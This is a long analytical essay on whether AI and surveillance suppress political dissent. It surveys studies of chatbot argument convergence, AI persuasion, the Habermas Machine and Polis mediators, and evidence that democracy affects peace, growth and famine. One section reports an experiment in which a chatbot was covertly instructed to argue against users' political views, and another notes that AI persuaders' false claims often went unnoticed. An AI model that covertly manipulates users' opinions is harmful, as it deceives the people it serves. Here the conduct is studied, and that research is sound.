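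In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some Americans of government monitoring before asking whether they would comment on a Facebook post about air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. Surveillance may therefore silence mild doubters more than the committed opponents a government most wants to silence.

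Punishing well-known critics can also fail to frighten others. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel's *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020) analysed more than 300 million tweets from before and after Saudi Arabia imprisoned prominent critics. The former prisoners mostly stopped criticising the government online, but their followers criticised it more, and other prominent critics carried on.

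Most evidence on facial recognition concerns what people say they would do. In a survey that the London Policing Ethics Panel published in 2019, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. Turnout in Budapest suggests that such answers predict attendance at large events poorly. They may better predict attendance at small meetings, where most opposition movements begin, because nobody can hide in a crowd at a routine meeting of 30 people.

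The longest-lasting effects on record come from human informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared neighbouring parts of East Germany where the secret police, the Stasi, had employed different numbers of informers. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched areas still trusted one another and their institutions less. Part of the damage probably came from learning that a friend or colleague had informed on them, which does not happen with cameras. An AI system that reads private messages might do less harm to friendships than the Stasi did, but it could reach everybody, and people who are unsure which conversations are private may avoid discussing whether to start a political party.

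## Whether chatbots and AI mediators narrow public debate

Surveillance and censorship mostly affect people who already have an objection to make. Chatbots could reduce dissent earlier, because people who take their questions to the same few models may never come across an objection. There is good evidence that different models make the same arguments, but much weaker evidence that this is making people's opinions more alike, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

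### Five models, one argument

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by language models with essays that people had written on the same questions. The human essays came from two American publications whose editors invited several writers to respond to each question. The *New York Times* series Room for Debate supplied 1,039 short essays on 195 questions, and *Boston Review* supplied 448 longer ones from 61 forums. Five models from different companies (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. The researchers left out questions whose answers change quickly, since the models had information that the earlier human writers lacked.

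Another language model picked out the main argument of each essay and judged whether it substantially overlapped with the others on the same question. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, and the model agreed with each of them on 93%. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other argument in its group. Larger groups leave more room for overlap, so Kim and colleagues calculated the share of unique arguments to expect in samples of the same size:

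*U*ₘ(*G*) = (1/|*G*|) × Σᵢ [ C(|*G*| − 1 − *d*ᵢ, *m* − 1) ÷ C(|*G*| − 1, *m* − 1) ]

Here *G* is the group, *m* is the size of the sample, *d*ᵢ is the number of other arguments that argument *i* overlaps with, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Each term is the probability that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of the arguments it overlaps with. Suppose nine people write essays and one person's argument overlaps with two others. Of the 70 samples of five that include that argument, 15 leave out both of the others, so the argument would look unique 21% of the time.

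| Share of arguments that were unique | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments for the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments for the same main argument, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same. Others wrote about religious purification, how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, or the advertisers who profited from the obsession. The models' answer is sensible, so a reader who got it from one chatbot would have little reason to look for other answers.

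Users can ask for more variety. When the researchers told each model to make its essays as different as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). But a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments the human writers had made. The five models together produced 74%, including 98% of the arguments made by several people but only 68% of those made by a single person. This gap matters for dissent because a new objection usually starts with one person or a few.

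The comparison probably exaggerates the variety that AI is replacing. Editors of a debate series have good reason to invite people who will disagree, so 65% is likely to be much higher than the figure for essays by nine ordinary citizens. Still, a good newspaper offers its readers a few writers chosen for their differences, whereas someone who consulted five chatbots would usually get the same view from all of them. Kim and colleagues also caution that they measured how distinctive the arguments were, not how good.

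Language models' arguments converge partly because of how the models are trained. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, point out that models learn to predict likely text, which favours common ideas over rare ones, and that training on human preferences tends to reduce variety further. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including some of the kind developers use in training, and all six rated essays with common arguments above essays with unusual ones. If developers rely on such ratings, later models could become more alike.

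Training that removes false or abusive answers also reduces variety, so a narrower range is not always a loss. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, therefore tried to identify which ideas disappear. They asked eight families of models for the best response to climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They then compared versions of the models from before and after the final stages of training. The later training changed which solutions the models mentioned, and a model trained specially on climate questions helped to preserve a broader range. Their method could show a regulator or a newspaper which policies chatbots have stopped mentioning, though somebody would still have to judge whether those policies deserved attention.

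### What people come to believe

Nobody read the essays in Kim and colleagues' study, so the study cannot show whether anyone's opinions became more alike. A writer might fill a model's outline with her own reasons, and readers might reject an argument even after seeing it in ten newspapers.

Some experiments have linked what models write to what people think. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions in a survey afterwards had shifted towards it. If millions of people used an assistant with the same leaning, their opinions might converge. But participants wrote about only one question, in one sitting, and the researchers had deliberately biased the assistant.

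The same model can give different people different answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked each question in pairs of wordings that people on opposite sides would use, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing only the wording reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for models whose weights anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed commercial models. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative also moved its answers towards that user's politics.

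These results are compatible with argument collapse, because Kim and colleagues gave the models no hint of who was asking. Together, the two studies suggest that a country might end up with two or three standard sets of opinions, with chatbots repeating each set to people who already lean that way. Its elections could be fierce even as the range of arguments within each party shrank. This remains a conjecture, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not test how the answers affect users.

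In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments from the largest political forum on the discussion site Reddit, posted before and after the release of ChatGPT. They scored each comment as liberal or conservative by comparing its phrases with those that members of Congress used in 2021. After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. Yet comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

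The researchers attribute the wider distance to replies that people probably wrote with AI. These replies tended to echo the post they answered, which strengthened agreement between people on the same side more than it softened disagreement between opponents. The shift was concentrated among people who had rarely commented and whose writing showed the most signs of AI after ChatGPT appeared. Comments that people probably wrote themselves also became more polite.

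Wang and colleagues had no direct record of who used AI, so they inferred it from features such as length and predictable wording. Their measure of ideology may also be sensitive to style. If AI makes comments sound more like speeches in Congress, a comment could score as more partisan even if its author's position hasn't changed. The fall in hostility does not have that problem, and it is close to what advocates of depolarisation want. But if a reply mostly repeats the post above it, people within each camp meet fewer objections from their own side.

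### One open conversation against eight weeks of hints

Models are very persuasive in direct conversation, which makes the similarity of their arguments matter more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

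| Persuader | Increase in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. In coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI average.

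The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and began to arrive within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were false. This is a problem for Mill's view that discussion corrects mistakes, because discussion can only do so if people give more weight to better evidence.

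In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, so persuasion affected what people did with their own money as well as their opinions. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

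Other experiments have also found that a conversation with AI can change political opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Argyle et al. (2025) also found significant effects, but tailoring the message to the person or letting people interact with the AI was only slightly more persuasive than a single generic message. If that holds more widely, detailed profiles of each citizen would do little to help a government persuade people, though it might still want them for policing.

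In all these experiments, participants were certain to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when no such conversation is guaranteed. They built a chatbot service with familiar features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal version, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

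Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a very small shift. A single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

After five weeks, the covert version had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never encountered the subject. But lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise basic income heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A couple of sentences about basic income in a reply about household budgets seem to have much less influence than a conversation devoted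 to it. Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a country's politics by altering its chatbot's instructions. To have an effect, the company would have to make the chatbot argue more openly, which users, journalists and auditors could notice. But Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. They add that even a small effect could decide a close election.

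The experiment is weaker evidence about the contented country, where citizens raised political questions themselves for forty years. Americans rarely do this yet. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. If people began to ask about politics every week, they would have something closer to the open conversation, and might have the next one before the effect of the last had faded. Neither Velez and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested that. The covert version also argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, whereas assistants would all have to lean the same way to make a population more uniform.

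Persuasion might weaken dissent without converting anyone. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while conversations intended to strengthen those beliefs did not strengthen them. People who are less sure of their views may be more willing to listen to opponents but less willing to stand for office or go on strike.

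Public criticism of a chatbot offers some protection against its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their mistaken economic beliefs with ChatGPT. A short warning that the model was politically biased made it less able to change their minds. Here the warning helped people keep mistaken beliefs, but it would work the same way against propaganda. Someone with an audience must be willing to give the warning, which is usually the job of an opposition party or a rival newspaper.

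### How the Habermas Machine drafts agreement

A mediator is supposed to produce agreement, so a fall in disagreement is no surprise. What matters is whether the people who disagreed had a fair influence on the result. The best-studied AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. The procedure takes about 15 minutes for each question:

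1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as votes and selects the drafts that do best.
4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
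5. Each participant privately writes a criticism of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements. The participants rank these and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The researchers had chosen the human mediators at random from the groups, trained them and offered them a bonus, so this does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Participants' criticisms improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a separate test, groups ranked revisions higher when the machine had seen their criticisms than when it had not.

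Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so an 80–20 split would score 60. Scores rose after mediation by the machine but not after people only read one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population gave similar results.

The results for minorities are mixed. An analysis of the texts found that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. Outside judges, however, saw no difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether a statement included the minority's view. Support for the majority's position also rose during the process. Dissenters therefore influenced the wording, and some also changed their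 minds. They were under no threat, and participants surveyed afterwards almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Their agreement is much better evidence of consent than approval in the policed country is.

How votes are counted also affects how much influence a minority has. Under the machine's rule, a statement that more than half of the group ranks first always wins. In a group of five, three people can therefore choose a wording that the other two dislike. The developers could use a rule that favours the minority, and in an earlier system they tested one that considered only the least satisfied member. No rule is neutral, so whoever chooses one makes a political decision that participants may never notice.

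### When agreement counts as success

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to using agreement as the measure of the machine's success. A group that discovered its members had irreconcilable positions might have learned something important, but by that measure the machine would have failed. The participants also write and rank alone, so they never have to answer one another. In the experiments, a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed questions likely to provoke offensive remarks. Palomo Hernández argues that this conflicts with Dahl's requirement that citizens control the agenda, but acknowledges that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

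Wichers and Henrik Skaug Sætra make similar criticisms of the way the machine values agreement. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sætra argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. People who meet may come to trust one another even if they agree on nothing, but a machine that collects their opinions separately cannot build that trust. The criticism also fits Mouffe's warning that every consensus excludes somebody. Although the machine is named after Habermas, Palomo Hernández points out that Habermas himself has called consensus unattainable and cares more about whether people argue in good faith.

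The machine's developers reply that its statements are proposals, which people can criticise or reject. People have to agree on something before they can act together. A statement could also record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, so that the group knows what to vote on. Writing in private also helps people who are shy or hold unpopular opinions, because they do not have to face the others.

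The reply works well for a group that needs a joint text, such as a residents' association writing to its council. It is less convincing for public debate as a whole. A mediator could record disagreement, but the developers trained this one to write statements that people would endorse, and they accept that in large groups this could produce bland text that says little. They have suggested dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in two further rounds. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 share an objection, and two of them sit at each table. If each statement contains only what most of the table accepts, the objection disappears in the first round. Organisers could prevent this by sending the main objections forward along with the agreed text.

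### Tools that leave disagreement visible

Polis, an older system, maps opinions rather than trying to write a common statement. Participants submit short comments and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they cannot reply. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which comments divide the groups and which have support in all of them. In 2015 Taiwan used it in a dispute over the ride-hailing company Uber. Supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups, but both wanted passengers to have proper insurance, and the government drew on such points when it wrote new rules. Anyone could still see where the two sides disagreed. However, a vote on a short comment reveals little about a person's reasons.

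Since the Habermas Machine appeared, larger consultations have combined this kind of voting with language models. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted from the city's next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 took part, and a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise about 4,000 ideas. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. This shows that a city can hear from about a tenth of its people in a month, but it is weaker evidence that AI can settle conflicts, because many of the popular ideas, such as having more medical specialists in town, had few opponents. The developers of the Habermas Machine acknowledge that people may behave differently when real political interests are at stake. For example, someone who expects a mediator to propose a midpoint between opposing positions has a reason to exaggerate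 their own.

The Japanese political party Team Mirai used a chatbot to gather objections to its manifesto and turn them into proposed changes. The party's founder, the software engineer Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with a chatbot that answered voters' questions around the clock, and came fifth with about 150,000 votes. He founded the party the next year. It published its manifesto online next to a chatbot, and readers could argue with the chatbot about passages they disliked. Anyone could read the amendments the chatbot drafted from these objections, and the party decided which to adopt. Team Mirai won a seat in the upper house of parliament in July 2025 and 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026.

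The Habermas Machine uses objections to improve a statement meant for the whole group to accept. With Team Mirai, an objection could change the programme of one party among several, and a voter whose amendment the party refused could support a rival. The election protects that voter more than the chatbot does, because the party controls the chatbot and chooses among the amendments. The party's seats show that people liked what it offered, but not that their objections had much effect on it. A party less interested in changing its mind could use the same system to find out which criticisms to rebut before its rivals took them up.

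## Whether societies with little dissent are better governed and more peaceful

People might reasonably give up some political argument in exchange for peace and good government. Hobbes promised an end to civil war, and Bell defends Chinese meritocracy partly by pointing to its results. Nobody has kept long records of how much dissent each country had, so researchers have mostly tested such claims by comparing types of government.

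### Civil war

The best-known test is *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), by Håvard Hegre, Tanja Ellingsen, Scott Gates and Nils Petter Gleditsch, which covers 1816 to 1992. They used a score for each government from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic), and included the square of the score in their model so that the risk of civil war could rise and then fall along the scale. They found that firm autocracies and firm democracies were about equally unlikely to fall into civil war, while the countries in between were most at risk. The usual explanation is that in-between governments let opponents organise but can neither satisfy nor crush them.

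This is the strongest evidence for the argument from order, because it suggests that the policed country could be as safe from civil war as Denmark. But later work has weakened it. In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) pointed out that the score partly measured violence. One of its categories describes intense, hostile and often violent political competition, and being placed in it moves a country towards the middle of the scale. When Vreeland removed the components that use this category, the relationship disappeared. The low risk in firm democracies is better supported, since Brookings (2017) reports that it appears across different sets of conflict data.

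Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, used a method that doesn't assume a particular shape for the relationship between regime type and violence. Their most consistent evidence that regimes between autocracy and democracy are more violent came from minor civil conflicts. Gleditsch and Ruggeri argue that earlier studies confused democracy with state weakness. Once they accounted for weakness, for example by noting whether a leader had taken power irregularly, democracy clearly lowered the risk of civil war. Civil wars in democracies also seem to be less deadly. Lacina, in *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars*, found that democracy was the factor most strongly correlated with fewer combat deaths between 1946 and 2002.

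Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 cross-country studies and concluded that democracy has a modest pacifying effect. Durable liberal democracies tend to be peaceful, and hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and autocratic features, are more prone to conflict. A modest effect is about as much as this kind of research could establish. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) calculated that democracy would have to cut the risk of a civil war starting by 80% or more before a standard study could reliably detect it, so most studies would miss an effect that halved the risk.

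### Killing by governments

A conflict counts as a civil war in these datasets only if two armed sides fight. The Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, but the datasets record no Soviet civil war in either year because the victims had no army.

In *Death by Government* (1994), Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle. Some of his figures are little better than guesses, and other scholars estimate much lower totals. But the largest killings took place under rulers such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, who had already destroyed their opposition.

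Hobbes's defenders can argue that preventing upheaval would prevent many massacres. The political scientist Barbara Harff (2003) found that almost all genocides and political mass murders since 1955 happened during or soon after a civil war, revolution or collapse of government. Among countries in upheaval, however, autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit genocide or political mass murder.

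Jones and Lupu found no sign that repression is worst in the middle of the scale from autocracy to democracy. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong (2004) found that repression falls only once a country is well towards the democratic end. A firm autocracy may therefore have as few rebellions as a firm democracy while its people are in much more danger from the police.

### Economic growth

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it. Countries tend to become democratic after a slump. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore blame democracy for the slump or credit it with the recovery. Their main model deals with this by including each country's income in the four previous years:

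*y*(*c*, *t*) = *βD*(*c*, *t*) + *γ*₁*y*(*c*, *t* − 1) + … + *γ*₄*y*(*c*, *t* − 4) + *α*(*c*) + *δ*(*t*) + *ε*(*c*, *t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per person in country *c* and year *t*, and *D* is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. *α* accounts for permanent differences between countries, *δ* accounts for events that affect every country in a given year, and *ε* is the variation the model does not explain.

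The estimate of *β*, the first-year gain, is about 0.8%. Most of each year's gain carries over to the next, because the four *γ* terms add up to about 0.963. In the long run, a lasting move to democracy therefore raises income per person by 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963), or about 21%. After 25 years the estimated gain is 17%, with an error range of roughly 6% to 27%.

The model's estimate would still be wrong if something else made countries both democratic and richer. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also used regional waves of democratization, such as those in Latin America and eastern Europe, to isolate political changes that did not begin with a country's own economy. This method gave an estimated gain from democracy of about 25% after 25 years. They think democracies grow partly because they invest more, provide better schooling and health care, and have less unrest. Democracies had riots or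 revolts in 23% of the years recorded, compared with 29% for other countries, though democracies are also richer on average, which could explain some of the difference.

The size of democracy's effect on growth is uncertain. Markus Eberhardt's comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth* showed that the result changes when a few observations are left out. Eberhardt's method still found a robust gain, but only about half as large, and a later paper, *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, put the average at around 10%, with differences between countries. *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* used a survey of 165 country experts to identify democratisations that economic turmoil had not triggered, and found that growth did not change detectably after them. But there are few such cases, and Doucette calculates that even with data on 180 countries, democracy would have to make a country about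 16% richer for a standard study to detect the effect reliably. This low statistical power also means that studies that do find a significant effect may overstate it.

The most direct challenge comes from *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025), which finds that democracy has slowed growth since 2001. A difference in democracy as large as that between Mexico and Denmark reduced growth by 2.2 percentage points a year. Autocracies often exaggerate their growth, but the result also holds when growth is measured by the brightness of lights at night in satellite data. To separate cause from correlation, the study uses historical factors that influenced which countries became democratic, such as how many European settlers died of disease in each country.

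*The Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021), an earlier version of the study, concedes that none of these historical facts is ideal for the purpose. For instance, a disease that killed settlers could also have held back the economy directly. The estimate is also very large. At the average growth rate in the sample, losing 2.2 points a year would leave a country's economy a third smaller after 19 years than it would otherwise have been. More plausibly, the estimate partly reflects other advantages that fast-growing countries had in those years. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a result from 1960 to 2010 will continue to hold.

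Hybrid regimes, which fall between democracy and autocracy, also do worst economically. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) extended the model of Acemoglu and colleagues to 2024 and compared all three types of government. In the long run, democracies were about 24% richer than hybrid regimes, and autocracies were about 18% richer. The gap between democracies and autocracies is well within the margin of error, so the averages give some support to defenders of firm autocracy.

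These findings give less support to turning an existing democracy into an autocracy. Campos and colleagues counted 177 moves away from democracy or towards autocracy, and none went directly from democracy to autocracy. The hybrid stage in between lasts almost 15 years on average. A democracy that gave up its opposition for the sake of order could therefore expect a long period as a hybrid regime, the type with the worst record on both peace and income.

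### What a democracy score leaves out

A country's score is a poor guide to how much dissent it has. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that their measure covers a bundle of institutions, including competitive elections, checks on the executive and open participation, which usually improve together. The gain they found is for the whole bundle, so free speech might account for most of it or hardly any.

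Findings from civil war studies that examine the parts of democracy separately are not especially favourable to dissent. V-Dem (2016) reports that clean elections go with a lower risk of civil war, but that the first improvements in freedom of expression and association seem to raise it. Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2020), in *Which institutions matter?*, found that freer and fairer elections do not reduce the risk unless a country also has a capable parliament or independent courts. People who can complain but cannot change anything may be angrier than people who have never been able to organise. If so, dissent makes a country safer mainly when power is also contestable.

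Experts would also find the contented country hard to score. It would earn high marks for free speech and freedom of association, and its elections would be clean but offer only one list of candidates. Depending on the index, it could look like one of the world's best democracies or a one-party state.

No government in these datasets was run by machines. Past autocracies relied on human police and soldiers to keep order, and in Campos and colleagues' data the average autocracy lasted about 17 years. Machines that reliably obeyed such a regime might spare it the damage coups do and let it plan further ahead. They might also remove its reason to keep workers healthy and educated, which is part of how autocracies have grown rich. We cannot tell from these datasets which effect would be larger.

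### Famine and the press

Famine allows a closer look at the effects of public criticism, because people have studied how governments learned that their citizens were starving. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that rulers never go hungry themselves, so they need elections and newspapers to hold them responsible when others starve. He also argued that a free press gives rulers early reports from the places where food is running out.

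The main example is China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed perhaps 30 million people, though estimates run from about 15 million to 45 million. Local officials reported record harvests to please their superiors, and no newspaper could contradict them. According to Sen, the government at one point believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did. India has had serious crop failures since independence in 1947, but no famine on this scale.

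Critics of Sen's rule cite several possible counterexamples. The Indian state of Bihar had severe hunger in 1966–67, though scholars disagree about how many people died and whether to call it a famine. Malawi had an elected government and a fairly free press in 2002, when hundreds or possibly thousands of people starved. Niger had a similar crisis in 2005. Sen's rule is therefore too strong if "famine" means any food crisis that kills many people, but it holds up much better for famines that kill millions.

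Sen also saw that the rule does not cover ordinary malnutrition and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen calculated that these killed so many more people in India than in China that the extra deaths exceeded those of the whole Chinese famine roughly every eight years. A free press and an opposition seem to be good at correcting sudden, visible errors such as famine, but much less good at correcting slow ones, such as mild undernourishment in a village, which do not make news.

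### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described China's problem in general terms in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), calling it the dictator's dilemma. The more power rulers have to punish people, the more reason people have to hide what they think, so powerful rulers cannot tell how much support they have. This goes further than Kuran's problem, in which citizens do not know what their neighbours think, because the dictator does not know what anyone thinks, including the ministers.

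The same fear keeps other bad news from the ruler. Suppose ten engineers each know that a dam is unsafe. If speaking up is safe and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the ruler is almost certain to hear about the danger. If they fear punishment and that chance falls to 5%, there is a 60% chance that all ten stay quiet, in which case the ruler hears the same praise for the dam as if it were sound.

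Some autocrats tolerate some criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left up many harsh posts about officials and policies but removed posts that might lead people to gather in the streets. The government could learn which officials people hated without letting anyone organise against them.

AI monitoring could replace dissent as a source of some kinds of information. A government can now use satellites and image recognition to estimate a harvest without asking local officials, so it need not repeat the mistake about China's grain. Software could also scan millions of private messages and detect that people in one province were short of food.

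People's opinions are harder to learn this way, because people who know that software reads their messages will be careful in those too. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that machine learning could make autocrats' mistakes worse. A system trained on what frightened people write will wrongly classify them as content, and the ruler may be more confident in that result because the system seems objective. A government could reduce the problem by monitoring what people do, such as which shops they queue at or whether they are trying to leave the country. Behaviour is harder to fake than praise, but it gives clearer evidence that people are unhappy than of the reasons.

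Monitoring people's messages is least useful for finding alternative policies. Someone who dislikes a farm policy may not know what should replace it, so even a perfect reading of their messages would not reveal a better one. An opposition party has a reason to work out a rival policy and its costs. AI could also draft such policies, but someone in government would have to want to consider them.

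Rulers can also have the information and refuse to use it. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign behind the famine. Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of officials who shared his doubts, and the famine grew worse. An AI system that reported the same failures would have been even easier to replace. Better monitoring would have given Mao accurate grain figures, but nobody could have made him act on them. China's leaders also had plenty of data about zero-covid, and kept the policy for nearly three years.

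### Agreeing too early

A society can lose information even when its rulers frighten no one. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes a game in which people each draw three marbles from a bag and then take turns announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Each person hears the earlier announcements but sees only their own marbles.

Suppose the first of ten players draws two red marbles and one blue, and says "red". The second draws two blue and one red. She knows that the first player saw at least two reds, so the marbles so far are either tied or mostly red, and she also says "red". By the third player, the earlier announcements outweigh anything he could draw. If the remaining eight players also draw two blue and one red, the group has seen 19 blue marbles and 11 red, but all ten have said "red". Their agreement depends on the first player's draw, even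 though nobody was biased, afraid or careless.

Experiments with real players have largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way. Some players ignored the others and announced the guess their own marbles supported, which helped later players. A dissenter who is probably wrong can still be useful because she reveals evidence that would otherwise stay hidden.

In another kind of model, agreement stops people from gathering evidence. Suppose five provinces each try a new school policy in ten towns. The old policy works in half of all towns and the new one works in 60%, though nobody knows the new one is better. If the provinces pool their 50 results and drop the new policy when it has worked in fewer than half, they have about a 6% chance of dropping the better policy. Nobody would then try it again and learn that it was better.

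If each province judges only by its own ten towns, each has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all five do is about 1 in 8,000. The provinces that persist will keep producing evidence, and the others can copy them later.

In computer simulations of scientists, Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) found that in some conditions a community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, but it also took longer to settle on an answer. Medical researchers may have settled too early on a wrong answer about stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

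In these models, less communication can help or hurt a group. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which ran 10,000 simulations for each network, groups settled on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, when everyone was connected to everyone else and the problem was hard. Small groups cut off from the rest could also get stuck, because they never heard about the better option. Zollman warns that no simple rule connects the number of links in a network to the quality of its members' beliefs.

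The narrower lesson for politics is that a group needs some members who go on testing an option after the majority has rejected it. In the contented country, where most people take advice from the same few AI assistants, early evidence against a policy would reach everyone at once, and perhaps nobody would try it again. Mill expected discussion to expose mistakes, but people there would have no new evidence to discuss. A government could avoid this by running experiments at random or telling some AI systems to pursue unpopular ideas, but it would have to keep doing so even when everyone was sure the experiments were a waste of money.

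### What conflict costs

Open political conflict also costs money. A fight between American parties over the federal debt limit raised the government's borrowing costs by about $1.3 billion in 2011, according to the Government Accountability Office. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19 cost the economy about $3 billion that it would never recover. These sums are small relative to the economy, but the country got almost nothing in return.

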